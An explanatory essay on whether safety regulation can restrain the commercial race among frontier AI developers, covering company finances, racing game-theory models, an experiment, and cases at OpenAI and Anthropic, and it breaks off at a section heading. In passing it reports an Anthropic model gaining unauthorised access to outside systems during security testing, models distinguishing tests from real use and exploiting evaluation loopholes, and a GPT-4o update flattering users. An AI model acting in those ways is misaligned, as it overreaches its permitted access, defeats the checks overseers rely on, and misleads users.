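# Can safety regulation govern the commercial incentives behind frontier AI?

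## What is the worry about regulating frontier AI companies?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single model can write software, summarise a contract, answer chemistry questions and work through a long task on a computer with little supervision. Only a few companies, known as developers, train these models. The most prominent are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet.

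Governments have slowly started to regulate these companies. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found in February 2026 that most efforts to manage the risks were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements. Many people doubt that such requirements will achieve much, mainly because they don't believe a safety rule can change the fact that developers earn more by moving fast.

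### What a developer sells and who pays for it

A developer usually keeps its model on computers it owns or rents, and sells access to it. Individuals pay a monthly subscription, while businesses mostly pay according to how much work the model does for them. Businesses are now the more important customers. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in November 2026 that they bring in most of the company's revenue (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, is a large part of the reason. Anthropic has no advertising business. More than 11,900 customers each brought it at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, and about 250 of them each brought more than $10 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

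Training and running the models takes enormous amounts of computing power, or compute, and developers buy much of it with investors' money. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 from Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and about two dozen others. In November it reportedly raised another $11 billion, according to Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. Anthropic went public on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026 and raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The offering valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Combs (2026) in *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*, and its market value exceeded $2 trillion for part of the first day.

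Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are among the companies with the most at stake, rent computers to Anthropic. Anthropic has promised them at least $269 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. They also resell Anthropic's models to their own customers and compete with it for users. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through their marketplaces, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Nolan found this figure in the prospectus, the document a company must give investors before selling them shares.

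The table compares Anthropic with OpenAI. Anthropic's sales and spending commitments come from a later version of that prospectus, summarised in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI has not published a prospectus yet, so its figures come from press reports.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $17 billion in July–September 2026 | $50 billion a year, at the pace of late September 2026 |
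| Growth over one year | About twelvefold | 77% |
| Valuation in November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| Promised future spending, mostly on compute | About $895 billion | More than $665 billion |
| Stock-market listing | November 19, 2026 | Planned for 2027 |
| Reported by | Nolan, Combs, CBS News | Deutscher |

### Why a better model is worth more if it comes sooner

Customers can move to whichever developer has the best model, and judging by sales figures, they seem to do so. OpenAI's growth slowed in the first half of 2026 and began to pick up after it launched a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June, though Deutscher noted that Brockman gave some of the credit to the company's office and coding products. Prices also fall quickly. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Anthropic lost about $600 million of revenue to discounts and to price cuts that came with new versions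 of its models. Nolan suggests that cheaper rivals may have forced it to lower prices.

Anthropic has also signed contracts that make sense only if its sales keep climbing. Within twelve months it must spend $70 billion of the total it has promised, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Four quarters of sales at the July–September rate would come to about $68 billion. The company is not in trouble, because it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Its net loss for the first nine months was $104 billion, but $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment.

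In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. She argues that developers will have to outpace their competitors to profit from this spending. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic as telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to speed up the development of its own models. Below, "commercial pressure" means the combined push from rivals, customers and investors toward speed or lower cost.

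### Five terms

An externality is a harm that falls on people other than those who profit from causing it, as when a factory's waste kills the fish that people downstream depend on for their living. Frontier AI has already produced small cases. Anthropic disclosed that its model had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems outside the company during security testing. Much larger harms are possible. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares, so everyone else would bear the rest of the losses from such a disaster.

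Safety practice is what a developer does to find and reduce the dangers of its models, through testing, safeguards, security and decisions not to release. In 2025, for example, several companies tested new models, could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop a biological weapon, and added safeguards before release. Such tests are called evaluations, and they measure what a model can do or tends to do in order to judge its risks. Safety practice costs money and sometimes loses the developer customers. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies. A company that strictly enforces such policies gives up this income.

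A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most developers' frameworks began as voluntary commitments, which are public promises with no legal penalty for breaking them.

Regulatory engagement is contact between government and developers that doesn't create binding rules, such as talks, shared testing and voluntary agreements. At the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, ministers and company leaders discussed the risks of frontier AI, but the summit created no new legally enforceable duties for companies.

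A binding rule is a legal duty backed by a penalty or by the power to stop a release. Anthropic faced ordinary rules of this kind when it went public. According to the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it could not sell its new shares until its registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission took effect, and anyone who claimed the commission had approved the shares would have committed a crime. A binding rule on safety practice would use the same kind of force, and might, for instance, forbid a developer to release a model before it had finished certain evaluations.

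### Conduct and payoff

Regulation can target a company's conduct or the payoff from that conduct. A government that wants a cleaner river can regulate conduct by ordering a factory to fit a filter. It can also change the payoff by charging the factory for every tonne of waste and letting the owners decide how to cut it.

Suppose an AI developer would earn an extra $500 million by releasing a model one month early, but the month of testing it skips would have prevented, on average, $2 billion of harm to outsiders. The company would gain from the early release even though society as a whole would lose.

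A conduct rule would require the month of testing. If the company obeys, outsiders are safer, but releasing early would still earn it $500 million, so it has an incentive to look for the quickest and least thorough test that the wording allows. A payoff rule might instead make the company pay for whatever harm its model causes. Releasing early would then earn it $500 million but cost it $2 billion on average, a loss of $1.5 billion, so the company would want to test even if nobody told it how.

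Real laws mix the two. A fine for skipping the test also changes the payoff, by the size of the fine multiplied by the chance that the regulator catches the breach. If skipping the test gains the company $500 million, a $1 billion fine with a one in ten chance of detection reduces that gain by $100 million on average, leaving $400 million. The fine outweighs the gain only if the regulator catches more than half of all breaches. A rule that charges for harm works only if someone can trace the harm to the model and the company can afford to pay.

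### The argument in steps

People state this worry in many ways and often leave parts of it out. The full argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Commercial pressure pushes safety practice below the level that society would choose.
2. Regulators can restrain only what they can specify and check.
3. Frontier AI changes too fast, and people understand it too poorly, for regulators to specify and check what matters.
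4. So safety regulation will leave the commercial drive intact.

Premise 1 rests on the externality. Society would choose a level of safety by counting everyone's losses, and a developer that counts mainly its own will stop short of that level. In models of racing, even a developer that cares about safety may cut it for fear that its rivals will.

Premise 2 relies on the familiar idea that rules are easier to enforce when compliance can be measured. A speed limit works because it is a number and the police can measure a car's speed, whereas an order to drive wisely would be much harder to enforce.

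Premise 3 draws on what researchers report about the technology. Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a developer could miss a dangerous ability before release. They also describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, while one that waits for firm evidence may leave people exposed. They recommend no policy and do not draw the pessimistic conclusion themselves. Mills adds that companies now run thousands of partly autonomous AI agents, which makes real-time auditing extremely difficult. She also reports doubts about outside evaluators of a developer's models, because some have close ties to the industry and share its funders. According to Rijo, Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it might "imminently" reach the point that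 its safety framework defines as dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. If AI does more of the research, rules will go out of date sooner.

### Who disputes which premise

Those who see little need for new rules tend to reject premise 1 because they think developers already face consequences for carelessness. According to Mills, President Trump is among those who expect a safe future for AI and point to the civil or criminal liability that a company could face for an unsafe product. Developers can also cite their corporate structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which the law requires to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. A trust with no financial stake in the company can elect most of its board. However, Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will slow frontier development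 only if the whole industry does.

Supporters of binding rules generally accept premise 1 but dispute premise 3. They argue that a regulator does not need to know how a model works inside to check whether its developer ran an evaluation, published the result and secured the model. Supporters of liability and similar charges instead dispute premise 2, because a law that makes companies pay for harm does not have to specify safe conduct in advance.

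People who want development to slow sharply or stop often accept all three premises but deny that the conclusion follows. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and now runs the AI Futures Project, a research group, told Mills that he did not believe AI could be safely scaled, and that the top companies should not use their vast computing power to improve models. On this view, poor understanding is a reason for a blunter rule, such as a limit on computing power, because a regulator can count chips and hours more easily than it can judge whether a model is safe.

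Others agree that regulators know too little today but think this can change. They propose that developers first reveal more about their models and share what they learn about the dangers with one another, governments and independent researchers. Binding rules would follow once more people understood the technology well enough to write them.

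## Why would a developer that values safety still cut it?

A developer can fear a disaster and still cut safety, because its rivals' choices affect both its chance of winning and the danger it faces. Economists and game theorists have built simple models of this problem, and a race between two companies is enough to show the main idea.

### Two companies in a race

Suppose two companies are racing to build the same product, and each can be careful or hasty. The winner earns 100. Both companies would lose 100 in a catastrophe, whoever caused it, so each wants to avoid a catastrophe as much as it wants to win.

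If both companies are careful, each wins half the time and the chance of catastrophe is 5%. Each company's average payoff is therefore 50 from the prize minus 5 for the danger, or 45. If only one is hasty, it wins 80% of the time, but the chance of catastrophe rises to 15%. If both are hasty, each again wins half the time, and the chance of catastrophe is 25%. The table gives the average payoff to one company.

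| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is careful** | 50 − 5 = 45 | 20 − 15 = 5 |
| **Company is hasty** | 80 − 15 = 65 | 50 − 25 = 25 |

If the company expects a careful rival, haste pays 65 and care pays 45. If it expects a hasty rival, haste pays 25 and care pays 5. Haste is better by 20 either way. The rival faces the same numbers, so both choose haste and get 25 each, when they could have had 45 each. They have also made a catastrophe five times as likely. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. (The sums let the winner keep the prize even if a catastrophe follows. Taking the prize away in that case lowers every payoff but leaves haste the better choice.)

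Both companies take the danger into account. Haste adds 10 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, an expected loss of 10 for the hasty company, and 30 points to its chance of winning, an expected gain of 30. For a company to prefer care, its loss in a catastrophe would have to exceed 300, three times the value of the prize. A fine on haste could also make care the better choice. The table leaves out people outside the two companies, who would share the danger without any chance at the prize.

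### How knowing a rival's progress can raise the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives an early mathematical model of this race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI has an 80% chance of succeeding and a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

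A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How much it minds losing depends on its "enmity", e. At an enmity of 0, the team is just as happy for a rival to succeed, while at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose there are n teams and nobody knows how capable anyone is, including themselves. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely whenever the team wins, which happens one time in n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

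s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose total safety. More teams or more enmity mean less safety. A larger μ means more safety, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. For example, if μ is 2 and enmity is 1, two teams take no risk, while five teams have a 60% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity lowers the chance for five teams to 20%.

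Giving teams more information can make the race more dangerous. The two fully hostile teams ran no risk when they knew nothing about either side's capability. If each learns only its own, the chance of disaster rises to 33%, and if both capabilities become public, it rises to 42%. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to make up for it. When everything is public, the leading team can also see how close its rival is. It can stay safe if it is far ahead, but if it is barely ahead, it has to drop almost all its precautions to keep its lead. But if skill matters little and enmity is low, making everything public can be safer than letting each team know only its own capability.

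This result challenges the hope that openness will calm the race, but Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, traced it to two extreme assumptions: the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. When they allowed luck to affect who wins, public information was often safer than private information. Teams that learned they were far apart competed less, and cutting corners gave less of an advantage. A later version of the same work, Emery-Xu's *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, finds public information more dangerous only when a small lead is close to decisive.

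### More firms and more resources

In both of these races, companies choose how much danger to accept but never run short of money. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), developers have limited resources, which they must split between speed and safety. They are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Spending on speed makes a firm more likely to be first, while spending on safety makes AGI less likely to end in catastrophe but delays it.

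If the industry's total spending is fixed and more firms divide it, each firm puts a larger share of its money into speed, because more rivals could reach AGI first. AGI then arrives sooner, and its arrival is more likely to end in catastrophe.

A firm that achieves AGI can also expect to gain by it only while the market is below a critical size. Above that size, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but firms race anyway. The economists' explanation, published by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work, is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

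A change to the two-company example shows how this can happen. Suppose a catastrophe costs each company 400 instead of 100, and the danger depends only on the more reckless company, so two hasty companies create the same 15% chance of catastrophe as one. If both are hasty, each can expect 50 − 60 = −10. If one quits, it gives up any chance of the prize but still faces the danger from its rival. Even if the rival then becomes careful, the remaining 5% chance of catastrophe gives the company that quit an expected loss of 20, which is worse than the expected loss of 10 from racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar trap in a separate model and calls it the "suicide region".

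This may be why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while investing billions of dollars in it. Bueno de Mesquita adds that such leaders may have a selfish reason to want regulation, because a rule that binds every firm reduces the pressure to give up safety to keep pace.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can make AGI either safer or more dangerous. In a small market, extra money or computing power lets firms work on safety as well as speed, and the danger can fall. In a market above the critical size, the danger rises. A plausible reason is that resources change how much a delay matters. Firms that expect to gain from AGI are impatient for it, but if they are rich it will come soon anyway, so they can take more care. Firms that expect to lose from AGI would like to put it off, but if they are rich, holding back delays it only briefly, so they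 have less reason to do it. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the danger in a crowded market and increase it in a market with only a few firms.

Economists disagree about whether having more firms makes development safer, and one of them, Polborn, has reached both answers. In Polborn (2025), *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, each developer chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the product stronger but a catastrophe more likely. A single developer chooses fairly tight restrictions. Developers are most reckless when there are two of them and become less so as more enter, because in a crowded field a slightly stronger product does less to change who wins. This holds when winning is worth much less to a firm than avoiding the catastrophe. A later Polborn paper reaches the opposite answer. It divides a fixed pool of resources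 among the firms, whereas in the earlier paper the only drawback of restrictions for a firm is a weaker competitive position. A government can't tell from theory alone whether to prefer two developers or five unless it knows which model is closer to the real industry.

Polborn's other main result is that every developer in his model ends up as reckless as the one that wants to win most. The danger depends only on the least careful developer, as in the changed example above. Once one company is hasty, its rival can add 30 points to its own chance of winning without making a catastrophe any more likely, and it would do so however much it feared the catastrophe.

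### When customers pay for safety

Safety can slow companies down, but it can also help them sell. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI company that sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The agencies will therefore pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes, or train the model further themselves. The AI company doesn't pay for the mistakes, but it can charge more for a safer model.

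Competition between the agencies can strengthen this effect. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. Each agency therefore tends to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profits.

Fierce competition also reduces the agencies' profits, so total spending on safety can fall. The AI company may spend too little as well, because it has to bargain over the price and the agencies keep part of the benefit. Suppose an improvement would cost the company $6 million and be worth $10 million to the agencies. If bargaining gives the company only half of that value, it would lose $1 million, so it won't make the improvement.

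Tsoy's model covers everyday errors and explicitly excludes catastrophes. A travel agency can count its chatbot's mistakes and see what they cost, but it can't learn much about a very rare disaster from experience, and most of the harm from one would fall on other people.

A safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 is worth $1 billion a year to the world. An agency that would lose $1 million in the disaster should pay at most $1,000 a year for the safeguard. Ten thousand such customers would together pay at most $10 million, or 1% of what the safeguard is worth.

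*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) also argues that fierce competition should encourage developers to prevent many types of accident, because much safety work is hard to separate from making a better product. But it argues that developers neglect the research needed to prevent catastrophes.

Customers don't always want more safety, either. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, notes that an AI company's business model can lead its users to demand more safety or less. Anthropic has caught paying customers breaking its usage policies, which suggests that some buyers would prefer fewer safeguards.

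### What people did in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival technology companies. Each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half.

Unsafe also paid more straight away. Two players got 2 units each if both chose Unsafe and 1 each if both chose Safe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player got 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

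A player who won or tied could still suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on their group. In the 90% group, someone who won by choosing Unsafe in every round would keep the money only one time in ten.

The analysis covered 338 people. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. Before the experiment, the researchers had predicted that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice between gambles, would affect how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group later.

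They then searched the data for other patterns, and the clearest was that players tended to copy their rivals. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same nearly doubled in the main analysis. The effect was weaker in the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, where it narrowly missed statistical significance.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were behind were estimated to be less likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these patterns don't prove that one player's move caused the next.

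Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without competition. Players' choices also couldn't harm outsiders. The rules gave the whole prize to whoever was ahead, even by half a step. In a nine-round race in the 90% group, a player facing an opponent who always chose Safe could win by choosing Unsafe just once, with a 10% chance of a setback. That would earn about 99 units on average, compared with 59 for always choosing Safe. Some players may have chosen Unsafe simply because they noticed it earned more.

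### How much depends on the assumptions?

The prize for a narrow lead matters just as much in the two-company example. Haste is the better choice there because it raises a company's chance of winning from 50% to 80%. If it raised the chance only to 60%, the company would gain 10 from the prize and lose 10 to the extra danger, so haste and care would be equally good. Below 60%, care would be better.

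So far, the AI market has had more than one winner, as the sales of OpenAI and Anthropic show. A race can still be dangerous when developers share the market. Polborn's formula can describe each developer's market share as well as its chance of winning everything, and the danger depends on how strongly those shares respond to a small difference between products. If one product is twice as strong as another, it might take two-thirds of the market or eight-ninths, and developers have a much stronger reason to cut safety in the second case.

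Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, examine where an early lead might come from. Users' data can improve a model, a developer can use its best model to help build the next one, and customers may find it hard to switch. In their model, two firms decide whether to release an AI product now or test it first. The bigger the advantage of being first, the more likely both are to release too early. This is also more likely when the firms use similar technology. If one firm's product is safe, the other's probably is too, so a firm that waited and found its product safe would probably face a successful rival with a head start.

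But competition can also make firms wait. If two firms have poor tests and similar products, each may prefer to let the other release first and see what goes wrong. Waiting makes sense only if they can learn from a bad release without it ruining them both. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can prevent further harm by withdrawing an unsafe product, but that assumption may not hold for the worst disasters.

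The idea of a single winner may describe developers' expectations better than it describes today's market. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests treating developers as rational actors who believe that whoever wins the race to AGI will all but decide humanity's future. A developer that believes this may race to be that winner even if the market has room for several.

The racing models also assume that more safety always means less speed. A month spent testing a finished AI model does slow a company down, but the tradeoff is weaker when the same work makes a product both safer and more reliable. In Tsoy's model, for example, extra safety training doesn't make the AI less useful. Faster testing would also weaken the tradeoff. If researchers find a way to do a month of testing in a day, a careful company will lose less ground to one that skips the test.

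Developers also have no reliable way to measure how much haste adds to the chance of catastrophe. At the original payoffs, haste is worthwhile unless it adds more than 30 percentage points. Polborn cites an early hydrogen bomb test that released two and a half times as much energy as its designers had calculated, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the fuel's ingredients would be almost inert. If AI developers disagree about the danger, the most optimistic one may determine how fast the others move.

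If developers come to believe that the danger is high enough, the race may stop being a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 online essay, considers two sides that can each build a superintelligent AI or hold back. If one side holds back, the other should too if the chance of catastrophe is above a certain threshold. That threshold depends on how bad a catastrophe would be, and is 10% if a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning is good.

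The same thing happens in the changed two-company example, where a catastrophe costs 400. If both companies are careful, each gets 30. A company that became hasty alone would get only 20, so neither has a reason to switch. Yet if each expects the other to be hasty, both choose haste and get −10. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to the plan. Each company would choose care if it could be sure the other would too.

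## What does the record show about commercial pressure and safety practice?

The racing models predict that developers will cut safety work when a lead is valuable and they expect their rivals to be careless. This is hard to check against real companies. A developer that shortens its tests may be hurrying to beat a rival, but it may also have automated the work, or decided that a new model differs too little from the last one to need months of study. Outsiders see only the shorter tests, and they can't observe how the same company would act without competitors.

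The best evidence that a company weakened a safeguard to keep up with rivals is its own admission, because it seldom gains by confessing it. Even so, the admission may mislead, since blaming rivals makes a company look better than admitting carelessness does. Insiders can reveal things that no company would publish, but many speak anonymously and each sees only part of the work.

The timing of policy changes is the weakest evidence of commercial pressure. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, lists four revisions between April and July 2026, a few months before Anthropic went public. Anthropic had also revised the policy in earlier years, and the dates alone can't show whether the share sale influenced the 2026 revisions.

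### Shorter tests at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). The newspaper had spoken to eight people who worked for OpenAI or tested its models from outside (Jikguard, *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months*, 2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 and sometimes less than a week with newer models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One current tester called the change "reckless". Some researchers inside the company said OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons.

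OpenAI told the Financial Times that automation had made its evaluations faster, and that it still tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

Both accounts could be true. A computer can put thousands of fixed questions to a model and mark the answers overnight. Other tests are slow because people have to do them. Someone trying to bypass a model's safeguards learns from each failed attempt, and a trial of whether a model helps novices in a laboratory cannot go faster than the laboratory work. Anthropic (2026) supported a large laboratory trial on biological risk and found that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

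Eight people's testimony is good evidence that testing got shorter, and OpenAI accepts this in its reply. It is less clear that testing also got worse, because nobody has published a comparison of what the long and short tests caught. The evidence about motive is weaker still, because it rests on timing. City AM notes that OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI at the time.

### How a flattering model passed its checks

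Two weeks after that report, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

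In training, OpenAI has a model answer many prompts, scores the answers, and adjusts the model to give more answers like those that scored well. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI believes that the new score and several other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it separately.

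The finished update then went through OpenAI's usual checks. The results of its automated tests of skills and behaviour generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The only warning came from in-house experts who had spent time talking to the model, some of whom said its behaviour felt slightly off.

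OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's negative impressions of an update should outweigh good test results and happy users. It launched the update and later said this was "the wrong call".

OpenAI mentions no rival or deadline in its account. The market still influenced the outcome, because users' approval helped shape the model and then helped persuade OpenAI to release it. In Tsoy's model, customers notice an AI system's mistakes and pay for a system that makes fewer, but OpenAI's users liked the mistake. A simpler explanation, that OpenAI didn't measure the flaw and so didn't see it, also fits most of the facts. The company has since promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials go well.

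Restoring the old version took about 24 hours, but a developer can't undo every bad release so easily. If a model has already taught someone to make a weapon, withdrawing the model won't remove that person's knowledge.

### The promise Anthropic rewrote

Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest case of a developer citing competition as its reason for weakening a safety commitment.

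Anthropic first published the policy in September 2023. It set out levels of dangerous ability and promised stronger safeguards, grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), before Anthropic's models reached each one. ASL-3, which Anthropic put into effect in May 2025, includes filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, along with security against theft by anyone other than governments. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more.

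In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly promised to train or release a potentially catastrophic model only with safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The next version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), replaced this promise with a different arrangement. The table compares the main terms. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

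| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Safeguards aren't ready** | Use stopgaps that give equal assurance. If that fails, withdraw the model or delete its weights. Pause training of equally capable models until security is good enough. | No general promise to pause. Delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors. |
| **A rival lacks safeguards** | Anthropic might lower its own requirements. | Anthropic recommends the strongest safeguards to the whole industry but doesn't promise to adopt them alone. |
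| **Security against theft by governments** | Required, at a minimum, for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. | A recommendation for the industry. |
| **Reporting** | Summaries of capability and safeguard reports when it releases a model. | A Risk Report every three to six months on the overall danger and the reasons for going ahead, covering some unreleased models. |
| **Outside review** | A yearly check that Anthropic followed its own procedures. | The same check, plus a public review of Risk Reports that cover very capable models and leave out important information. |

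The old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its own requirements if another developer was about to reach a dangerous level of ability without equivalent safeguards. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. It would still have to acknowledge the overall risk and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the 2023 footnote covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic widened it in the second version of the policy, in October 2024.

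Under version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up research. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its close competitors can show that they have contained the risk of catastrophe and it has not yet matched them. It does not promise to delay in the situation that worries people most, a close race against careless rivals.

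Anthropic's main argument for the change was that the danger depends on what all developers do. It wrote that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone".

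Anthropic had other reasons as well. It had hoped that when its models reached a dangerous level of ability, there would be clear evidence it could use to persuade governments and rivals to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Governments were putting competitiveness and growth first. Some of the security Anthropic might need was also beyond any single company. It cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which concluded that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Williams and Freund also mention that the old policy had an incentive problem, because a company that must pause when its model crosses a line has a reason not to admit that the model has crossed it.

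Anthropic says the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it expected that careless rivals might one day force it to. This reasoning is similar to the changed two-company example, in which a company that would prefer to be careful can choose to rush just because it expects its rival to rush.

As Williams and Freund stress, Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard already in place, and they came to view the revision more favourably than they had at first. They never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. Their main concern is that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because doing so would now damage its reputation less.

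Others felt misled. A critic in the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that nearly every Anthropic employee he had asked about the policy called it an explicit commitment and told him to hold the company to it. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic no longer promises to withhold potentially unsafe models if someone else has released such models first.

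Anthropic offered its Risk Reports as partial compensation, and the first one received an outside review that the policy didn't yet require. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its Claude Opus 4.6 model automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey of the model's use, but METR found that the sample was too small and the answer choices too crude to provide much evidence. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

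METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had only that evidence, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR doesn't blame commercial pressure for the weak analysis. But Anthropic was satisfied with evidence that an outside evaluator found inadequate, on a question where a different answer could have been expensive.

### The exit in OpenAI's framework

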